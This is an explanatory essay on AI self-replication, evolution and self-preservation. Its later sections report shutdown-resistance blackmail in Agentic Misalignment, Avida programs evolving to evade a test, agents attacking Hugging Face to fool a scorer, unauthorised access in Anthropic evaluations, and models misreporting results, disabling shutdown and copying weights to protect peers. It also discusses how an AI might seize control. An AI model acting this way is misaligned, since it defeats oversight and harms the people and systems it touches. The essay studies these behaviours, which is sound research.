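Robots also have a vitamin problem. Each joint needs a precise gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million gearboxes of one important type each year, and a simple humanoid needs six of them, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make 10 to 30 times as many gearboxes by 2030 if demand rose sharply. Making ten million humanoids a year would also take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to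 120,000 to run them. These figures assume that humans do the work, since the analysis mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when an AI population might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

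Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back mainly by their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are extremely sensitive, and a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not economical. He also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it would need. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

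Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire a person for the remainder. These workers are like the parts that the lunar factory has to import. If every new factory needs a few people, a larger AI population needs more of them. A general-purpose robot could change this, because it could fill many different gaps, including repairing other robots. It would lower r in the formula for missing parts. The two forecasts depend mainly on whether such a robot will be cheap and durable enough, and the robots of 2025 were too limited to settle that question.

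AI might be able to control the process long before it could do the physical work. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and doubts they would put up with it. In the NASA study's terms, such an AI would have closure in information but not in matter.

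Cotra considers this dependence a limited protection. An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, but one could plausibly take control while people still maintained its hardware. The number of people it needed would then matter a great deal. It would be hard to coerce or recruit tens of millions of people without being stopped, but the system might manage a few thousand.

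## Testing for evolution: do the copies vary, inherit and compete?

A population of machines doesn't have to build its own hardware to evolve. Viruses evolve although cells make all their parts.

Evolution matters to whether a machine is dangerous because it can produce traits that nobody designed. Bacteria, for example, became resistant to antibiotics because a few happened to carry mutations that protected them from a drug, the drug killed their competitors, and the survivors passed the mutations on. Self-copying software could likewise evolve ways to evade whatever people use to remove it. A safety test on the original program would then be poor evidence about its distant descendants.

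The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
3. Differences in reproductive success: some variants leave more offspring than others.

A population can seem to meet the last condition when it doesn't. Suppose that agents with blue icons happen to run on faster servers and so make more copies. Blue icons will become more common, even though they don't help the agents copy themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires the trait itself to be partly why its carriers leave more copies.

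To test for evolution, an investigator can compare copies from several generations and see which differences are still present two generations later. The investigator can then add one of these inherited traits to copies that lack it and check whether they make more working copies than before.

### How many errors a line can survive

Some copying errors are necessary for evolution, but too many destroy what earlier generations have gained. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose that a genome has L letters and that the copying process gets each letter right with probability q. The chance of an exact copy is then q^L. Suppose also that the original genome leaves σ times as many offspring as its mutants do, and that mutants never change back. The original survives in the population only if

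σ × q^L > 1

For example, if the original leaves twice as many offspring as its mutants (σ = 2) and copying makes one error per 1,000 letters (q = 0.999), a genome of 500 letters has a 61 per cent chance of being copied exactly. It survives because 2 × 0.61 = 1.22, which is more than 1. A genome of 1,000 letters has only a 37 per cent chance, and 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, so its mutants gradually replace it even though they leave half as many offspring. The limit here, which Eigen called the error threshold, is about 693 letters, and a longer genome needs more accurate copying to survive.

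Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copies of software usually vary too little to evolve much. For this reason, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, class most computer viruses as only a marginal case of evolution. Some viruses spread more than others, but new variants come only from the people who write them.

### Programs that evolved

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran Tierra, a simulated computer that he had designed to copy programs imperfectly. He put a single program into its memory, 80 instructions long, which did nothing except copy itself. Tierra occasionally changed instructions at random, and it deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. The programs then evolved in ways Ray had not designed. Shorter ones soon appeared, since they took less time to copy. One parasite, with 45 instructions, had lost the code for copying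 and used a neighbour's instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some even caused parasites to copy them.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, gives each program its own memory and can reward it with extra processing time for solving problems. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded programs for nine logical operations, the hardest of which checks whether two numbers match, digit by digit. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only that operation. It had to build on simpler abilities that were useful in themselves.

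Ray and the Avida researchers started with a program that could already copy itself, but in *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random data. They filled a simulation with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again. In 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over. This could happen even without random mutations, because the programs altered one another. The outcome depended on the programming language, and in one very simple language no self-copying programs appeared. They are also much less likely to arise this way on ordinary computers, which do not run random pieces of each other's data as code.

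### Language models that reproduce with errors

All these programs were tiny, and none of them was a language model. Hintze therefore tested whether language models could meet the three conditions. The models were small enough to train from scratch in every generation, and they reproduced in a cycle:

1. The researcher's software gives a model the phrase "Let there be life!" and the model writes out a string of text, its genome.
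2. The software runs the genome as a program, which creates a new network and trains it on the text of the genome.
3. The software gives the new model the same phrase, and it writes out a genome of its own.

The cycle uses the genome both as instructions and as text to copy, as in von Neumann's scheme. The software, which Hintze calls "the box", supplies the computing power and picks each character at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that has not memorised its genome perfectly sometimes writes a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations.

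The simplest ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. All the mutants failed, because almost any change to the code broke it. One, for instance, saved its trained model under a misspelt name, so the box could not find it. Hintze then added some text that the program ignored, so that mutations there would be harmless. One mutant's change to this text appeared in all 20 of its offspring, and in all 20 offspring of one of those, so the mutations were heritable.

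To see whether selection would improve the models, Hintze needed an ancestor with room for improvement. He used one that copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time, and gave each of 100 organisms the same computing budget. An organism spent part of the budget on its own training and the rest on offspring. The number of offspring was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

where B is the budget, C the cost of the organism's own training (its development) and R the cost of each offspring. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, all in trillions of calculations, the ancestor produced 24 offspring. On average only 1.3 of them were exact copies. The box then picked the next generation of 100 at random from everyone's offspring. A line could therefore succeed by training more cheaply, which left more of the budget for offspring, or by copying more accurately, which made more of the offspring viable.

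Two mutations transformed the population.

| Organism | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation slightly enlarged the network. Training then took more resources and the organism had three fewer offspring, but it produced ten more exact copies. The second mutation made the network learn faster. After 16 generations, copying accuracy had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent, and all 88 viable organisms carried both mutations, though nobody had chosen either.

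In an earlier version of the experiment, the software chose parents by how quickly they could reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant's genome was so badly damaged that it hardly trained its network, which made it extremely fast. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

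Hintze also followed single lineages in which he selected for only one ability. One lineage had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones in a simple game. Its score rose from 47.5 per cent to 100 per cent in 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect its reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines of text that held them had mutated, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about the facts. A safety rule would probably decay in the same way, unless copies that lost it left fewer descendants.

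### Why exact copying stops evolution

Training a new network in every generation is practical only for tiny models, so Hintze tried two other ways for a model to reproduce with variation.

In one experiment by Hintze, the models passed their weights directly to their offspring, and a line of code in each organism's program changed some of the weights at random. Most changes that had any effect damaged the program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, organisms had come to write a # in the middle of the line that changed the weights, which made the computer ignore the rest of the line. These organisms took over because they made exact copies of themselves and so had no fatally damaged offspring. Hintze then prevented exact copies from reproducing, and all 80 populations in that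 experiment died out.

The other method was teaching, for which Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real but small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A model this size cannot write out everything it has learned as a genome, so the parent instead produced a large amount of text, and a new network learned to imitate it. After about two billion tokens, which took two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a good graphics card, the child could copy the genome well, and most of its own offspring were viable. But on a set of standard tests, it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one graphics card.

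A capable model can therefore copy its weights exactly, in which case the copies do not evolve, or it can teach a new network, which ends up without much of the original's knowledge. This is the study's most important result for judging present systems, because all the models that copied themselves between computers in the experiments described earlier used exact copying.

Large models may still be able to evolve despite this result. Hintze tested only a few mutation rates and network sizes, and cheaper training would make teaching more practical. The result also applies only to the weights, which are just one part of an agent.

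### Notes, prompts and fine-tuning

An agent can also pass on its instructions, tools and notes, so copies with identical weights can still inherit differences.

Suppose that half the agents in a population have a note explaining how to rent servers cheaply. Agents with the note make three working copies each, and the others make one. If agents with the note pass it to every copy, their share of the population rises from 50 to 75 per cent in one generation.

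But agents may shorten or rewrite their notes. If only 60 per cent of the copies keep the useful part, the note's share falls to 45 per cent, even though it still triples reproduction. By Eigen's rule, the note will not disappear, because 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 is greater than 1. Its share will settle at 40 per cent. The note would disappear if fewer than a third of the copies kept the useful part.

Evolution through notes avoids the problem that ruined most of Hintze's populations with mutating weights. A random change to the weights can destroy an agent's ability to copy itself, but a bad note usually leaves that ability intact. An agent can also change its notes deliberately, writing down a better method when it notices that something failed. A summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that evolving AI could pass on such acquired traits and improve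 itself by design, instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use the term "evolvable AI" for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), suggest that regulators should therefore assess the whole system around a model. For example, checking that two agents have identical weights would miss any differences in their notes.

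An agent could also fine-tune its copy, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. If the copy inherited these examples and altered them before making its own copy, the line would have both heritable variation and reproduction that takes few resources. Hintze thinks this is the most plausible way for large models to keep changing, but he did not test it. He would call it "Lamarckian self-modification", not Darwinian evolution. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

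Whether the copies vary by chance or through deliberate improvement makes little difference to safety. Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, and a line that deliberately improved its methods could become harder to control more quickly than one that relied on chance.

The evidence for this kind of evolution is so far incomplete. In Anthropic's test, copies left notes for later copies, which showed that useful information can pass between generations, but different sets of notes did not compete to produce more copies. Nobody appears to have shown variation, inheritance and competition together in a population of capable agents that copy themselves. Notes also cannot give a weak model the ability to carry out the methods they describe.

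### Would selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI will evolve even if it never copies itself without permission. Companies make many different AI systems and base new ones on old ones. Customers and competitors adopt or imitate some systems more than others. This meets Lewontin's conditions, because inheritance requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones.

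He then asks which traits would spread. Accuracy and a low price help, but so do some traits that are bad for people. If one AI system is easy to switch off and a company depends on another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to still be running a few years later. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent has more options, so it may make more money, and other companies may copy it.

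Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI system's information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Animals often help their relatives, or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, since AI systems are not related to us and may eventually need nothing from us. Competition would also put a company or country that insisted on safer systems at a disadvantage. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

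His definition of selfishness is broad enough to include an AI system that takes over someone's job, even if the system has no idea what a person is. AI could therefore become much more selfish in this sense without becoming any more likely to deceive people or resist being switched off. The argument also includes no estimate of how strongly competition favours harmful traits over useful ones.

### People as breeders

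Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more descendants, including dog breeding. But the reasons for expecting selfishness come from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish, by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies and sometimes by killing them.

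Boudry and Friederich focus on who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated animals and AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want fierce dogs, and an army might want AI that is good at killing.

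Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people who choose between AI systems are often not free to choose the safest. A company that picks a less profitable system may lose its customers to a competitor that picks a more profitable one. If competition determines what people select, he sees little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection.

Both sides are partly right, and much depends on whether the people choosing can see the trait. A dog breeder can easily recognise a dog that bites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will increasingly have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At ten million uses a day, the failure would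 happen about 100 times daily.

Selection can even produce traits that defeat a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case from Avida. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs still evolved to reproduce faster, because they had also evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

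This case weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They say that an AI system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so selection by people can't explain how it became selfish. But Ofria's programs had no intentions. They came to behave differently under test because the ones that did so survived. Developers who discard every model that fails a safety test could produce the same result without meaning to. They could make it less likely by varying the tests and examining the models' internals as well as their behaviour.

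Müller and colleagues call selection by people the "breeder" scenario. In their "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and nobody chooses which survive. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous, so the dispute is mainly about how close it is. Boudry replied to *Evolvable AI* in a published commentary, which *What Does AI Want?* introduces to a wider audience. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments by breaking into other computers. Those experiments show that people could lose control of AI reproduction, but not that the copies would then evolve.

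### Commercial model lines

Successive versions of a commercial model, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, vary. Developers may train each new model from scratch, but they reuse data, code and methods, so it still inherits a good deal from earlier versions. Inheritance is less orderly than in animals because companies also borrow ideas from one another. Some versions attract many users and influence later ones, while companies withdraw others.

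These lines evolve in a loose sense, but people do the copying and most of the selecting. Hintze compares this to improving a bus timetable. A computer can generate variants and keep the best, but the timetable does not reproduce itself. Similarly, GPT-4 did not compete with other models for the chance to make GPT-5. This could change if companies let their models decide how to train the next ones. Boudry and Friederich point out that such models might plan the changes, so the process still need not resemble evolution in the wild.

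People can still select for traits that nobody intended. Lopez (2025) recounts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that when OpenAI retired a popular model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, many users grieved for it as they would for a friend or partner. After a campaign, OpenAI brought it back within days. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would object to switching off AI systems that they found charming. GPT-4o's return fits that prediction, and it didn't require the model to want to survive. But this is only one case, and OpenAI still made the decision.

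### Personas that spread through people

Adele Lopez mainly studied a stranger kind of copying, in which a chatbot's personality spreads. Lopez read posts from hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" and taken on a persona with its own name. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many users then began posting the personas' writings online, and some eventually let the chatbot write nearly everything they posted.

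Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer descriptions of a particular persona that let a user continue it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and they produced the expected kind of persona about half the time. As with an agent's notes, none of this requires changing the weights.

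The personas and their seeds vary, but inheritance is harder to establish. A copied spore can pass on a persona's traits, but Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Nearly all the cases could be traced to ChatGPT, so two users who had never seen the same seed could get similar personas because they were using the same model. To show descent, an investigator would need to find something distinctive, such as an odd phrase or a spelling mistake, that passed from one persona to the next.

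The evidence for differences in reproductive success is weaker still. Lopez did not count how many new personas each seed produced. The posts became less frequent after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which shows how much the personas depended on their host but does not show that some variants spread better than others. Lopez also found personas writing texts meant to end up in the training data of future models. If this worked, it would give the personas another route of inheritance, but Lopez does not show that it has.

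Lopez calls many of the personas parasites because they reinforce their users' false beliefs and get those users to spread them. One commenter objected that this ignores users' motives. If users believe a chatbot is a conscious being in trouble, they post its messages to help it. The commenter added that Christianity also spreads through people who believe it. Lopez replied that a persona can still harm its user even when the user acts willingly and from good motives. Lopez also thought some of these relationships were harmless and psychosis was the exception.

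The commenter's question matters for evolution because users' beliefs help determine which personas spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One possible prediction is that personas that keep their users active online will spread more than those that make users withdraw, because a parasite that disables its host too soon is less likely to reach another.

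The personas are also an example of people selecting without breeding. A breeder has a goal for the whole population and can stop unwanted animals from reproducing. Here thousands of users each copied whatever moved or impressed them, and nobody oversaw the result. Boudry and Friederich describe the careless copying of songs, rituals and superstitions as relatively blind evolution for the same reason. If seeds do pass on their differences, users could select for personas that are good at getting copied, even if no user wants that outcome.

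## Testing orientation: whose goal is the continuation?

A chatbot persona can spread without having any goal, because its users do the copying. An AI agent that copies itself to another server before a shutdown does its own copying, but it may still be serving somebody else's goal. Its user may have asked for a backup, or the agent may have copied itself so that it could finish a task.

The copying experiments described earlier can't show whose goal the copying serves, because researchers ordered the models to copy themselves. Such experiments measure capability, which is what a system can do when told to. Answering the question also requires measuring propensity, which is what a system tends to do unasked. A model that copies itself in nine out of ten trials on command might never try unasked, and a model that often tries unasked might always fail.

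### Four reasons to keep going

A system may preserve or copy itself for any of four reasons:

1. Instruction: someone told it to, as the makers of the WannaCry worm did.
2. Another goal: it has something else to achieve and needs to keep running to achieve it. This is the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom described.
3. Imitation: people have written many stories about machines that fight for their lives, and a language model trained on them may act out the role when its situation resembles one.
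4. Valuing continuation: it acts to keep going even when nobody has asked it to and nothing else depends on it.

All four can lead to the same act. Suppose an agent is cataloguing a museum's photographs when it reads that its server will shut down at midnight, and it copies itself to another server. An investigator can look for the reason by rerunning the episode many times and changing one thing at a time. The investigator can remove the instruction by deleting anything in the agent's prompt or notes that tells it to stay available, or remove the other goal by telling the agent that a colleague has already finished the catalogue. The investigator can also change the framing by giving the same facts in a dull maintenance log instead of a dramatic exchange of emails, or make copying harmful by arranging for it to erase some of the photographs.

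| Reason | Remove the instruction | Remove the other goal | Change the framing | Raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stops | Continues | Continues | Stops if the cost breaks a more important instruction |
| Another goal | Continues | Stops | Continues while the goal is at stake | Stops once copying does the goal more harm than good |
| Imitation | Continues | May continue | Changes sharply | Hard to predict, since the story matters more than the cost |
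| Valuing continuation | Continues | Continues | Continues | Gives up other goals in order to keep going |

Real results will rarely match one row exactly, partly because a system can have several reasons at once. If developers rewarded a model thousands of times during training for finishing tasks, it may go on acting as if it had a task after the investigator has deleted the task from the prompt. A model may also take an odd framing as a sign that it is being tested, and behave better than usual. And a test can easily miss occasional resistance to shutdown, as it can miss the rare failures described earlier.

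### Having a goal and serving one

Philosophers call a goal intrinsic if it belongs to a system because of the way the system exists, and derived if it comes from someone else. A clock's goal of showing the right time is derived, since showing the wrong time makes no difference to the clock.

Immanuel Kant gave a classic account of the difference in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called an organism a "natural purpose" because it is both the cause and the effect of itself. A tree's leaves feed the branches that bear them, and its seeds grow into more trees. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace a lost wheel or produce a second watch. Its purpose comes from the watchmaker. Closure of constraints is a modern descendant of Kant's idea. Kant thought that people cannot make sense of living things without judging them as if they had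 purposes, but he didn't claim that they really do.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas explained why staying alive might matter to the organism itself. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism lasts only while it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings, so its existence always depends on what it does. Jonas criticised the early cyberneticists for crediting target-seeking machines such as homing torpedoes with purposes, because he thought a torpedo has no purpose of its own and only serves the navy's.

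Ezequiel Di Paolo, who helped formulate the conditions for agency described earlier, argued in 2005 that things can go better or worse for a system only if it notices that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and corrects its course in time. Without this ability, which he called adaptivity, a system that can perish merely holds together until it breaks, and its only norm is to exist or not. A bacterium shows adaptivity by swimming towards more sugar while it still has enough to live on.

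Masumori and colleagues argue that OpenLife's rule about empty budgets gave its agents norms of this kind, and the agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. But the researchers wrote the rule, and an agent's files would survive its "death". In Jonas's terms, the agents were serving a rule about survival. They could also have been playing the part of artificial life. Their prompts didn't say they were in an artificial life experiment, but the researchers hadn't hidden it, and several agents ended up discussing the research.

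Daniel Dennett denied any deep difference between intrinsic and derived goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he asked readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century and building a robot to carry their hibernating bodies there. The robot would have to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for centuries, with no one to consult. All its goals would derive from its owner's wish to survive. But people are related to their genes roughly as the robot is to its owner, because natural selection built bodies that kept genes going, so if the robot's goals are merely derived, ours are too.

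For Dennett, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having one. Someone trying to take the robot's fuel could not predict its response any better by knowing that its goal of survival was derived.

Dennett is right that a goal's origin doesn't predict what a system will do next, but whether the goal depends on another goal does predict it. In the photograph example, an agent that keeps running only to finish the catalogue will stop when the catalogue is done. Bostrom distinguishes instrumental goals, which serve another goal, from final goals, which don't. This distinction is separate from the one between derived and intrinsic goals. For example, a developer could train a model to value its own survival above everything else, and that goal would be both derived and final.

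A defender of Di Paolo could answer that a goal's origin also predicts how easily the goal can change. Developers can retrain a model so that it no longer acts to preserve itself, and it will run as well as before, but a bacterium that stopped maintaining itself would die.

In the short run, an agent that resists shutdown to finish a task can do as much damage as one that values running for its own sake. Cancelling the task stops the first agent from resisting, but the second would still have a reason to resist no matter how its task changed. It might also cooperate for months because that was the safest way to keep running.

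### Models facing replacement

The best-known tests of propensity come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the design. A model received a role at a fictional company and access to its emails, which revealed a conflict over the model's goal or a plan to replace the model. In many cases the model acted against the company to defend its original goal, sometimes through simulated blackmail. In the most famous scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive planning the shutdown was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

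When Lynch and colleagues then removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, blackmail almost disappeared. In another version, the company kept the model's goal but planned to replace the model with one that shared it. Most models still turned to blackmail at considerable rates, although their replacement would have pursued the same goal. They may have valued their own continuation, but imitation would produce the same result, because the story still contained a threatened machine and a guilty secret.

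Another of their results counts against the simplest version of the imitation explanation, in which a model plays along with an obvious fiction. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. Since the researchers did not assign runs to these two groups, the groups may have differed in other ways.

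Critics objected that the scenarios left the model no options except blackmail and failure. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had built them this way. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind researchers, in March 2026, traced the earlier results largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

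This result favours the explanation that the models were protecting another goal, or were obeying what amounted to an instruction to succeed whatever the consequences. It might also explain why models used blackmail when their replacement shared their goal. They could have been responding to the emphasis on the goal without working out whether achieving it still depended on them.

The criticism is mainly about how often such situations arise, which a laboratory test can't measure. The rate of a behaviour in ordinary use is

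P(behaviour) = P(situation) × P(behaviour in that situation)

if it happens only in that situation. Suppose a threatening scenario comes up in one task in a million and a model resists in 80 per cent of them. Over ten million tasks a day, that makes eight cases of resistance daily. If the model resists only 1 per cent of the time, there is one case every ten days. Tests like Anthropic's estimate the second factor, and critics are right that people can't read the first from it. But developers can also misjudge the first factor, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

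### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require breaking into software. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

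The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete as intended, which ExploitGym's creators estimate at 30 to 40 per cent of the total. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to produce correct answers to any task within four hours. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

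METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
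| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent acted mainly to find solutions or records. Survival was not among the categories of motive.

The agents' treatment of the end of their own runs is more informative, because it resembles the test of increasing what an agent must give up. Some of their experiments would probably crash the agent that tried them or end its chance of passing, so the agents looked for volunteers. They often chose agents that had already seen an answer in a way they thought the scorer would punish. One such agent had a very large computing budget left and worried about wasting it. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded that its own prospects were close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to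 pass, cancelled a risky experiment because the likely benefit was too small.

One would expect this if running mattered to the agents mainly as a way to get a good score. The agent that started the message board behaved similarly. When a newcomer appeared with the same task and a larger budget, the older agent sent it notes so that it could take over the research. The older agent preserved the work and did not try to extend its own run at the newcomer's expense.

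The volunteers were under pressure from other agents, so the evidence is less clear than an experiment's would be. One wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but then apparently agreed to do so. Its remark could reflect a slight preference for continuing, a human phrase picked up in training, or a rough estimate of its remaining chances. Training may also explain why the agents were willing to help one another. One researcher told METR that developers had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the message board as instructions.

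The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view uncritically. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind the other 95 per cent, so the investigators couldn't rerun it without the scorer to see whether it would still attack. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, investigate the underlying motives and how they arose.

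Even with these gaps, the incident is strong evidence that a system can be dangerous without a drive to survive. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, although many had recognised that it was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. A system that would accept its own end for a better score, or for other agents' scores, is no safer for it, because the prospect of a shutdown would do little to deter it.

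### Anthropic's own incidents

The break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. Anthropic stated that no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

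Anthropic was judging its own models, partly by what they had written about their beliefs. In a later assessment, it conceded that it had trusted those statements too much and reported a fourth incident. Its researchers tested the models' explanations by restarting the models from points in the original record with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had insisted that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that it was unauthorised.

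Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

These findings are weak evidence of how the models would react to a threat of shutdown, because none of the incidents involved one. A model that values continuing has no special reason to copy itself while nobody is trying to stop it. The method, restarting a model with altered evidence, is more useful here than the verdict. It is the kind of test the four reasons require, and an investigator could use it after any incident in which a model resisted shutdown, provided the company had kept the model available.

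### Protecting other models

An organism can act for its own kind at the expense of itself. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting helps to protect the colony. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 when natural selection favours such behaviour:

r × B > C

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when rB > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For human siblings r is one half, and for exact copies it is 1. If exact copies of an agent had evolved by natural selection, we would expect each to give up its run whenever the others gained more than it lost. No existing line of models has evolved this way, so any loyalty between them must have another source.

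In March 2026, researchers led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, reported that models protect other models from shutdown. They placed each model at a fictional AI company and asked it to grade another model's work or manage the files containing its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. According to the abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, nobody told the models to protect a peer, and they learned only of their past interactions with it. All eight models still protected peers to some degree, by misreporting results, disabling shutdown mechanisms, pretending to comply or copying weights elsewhere.

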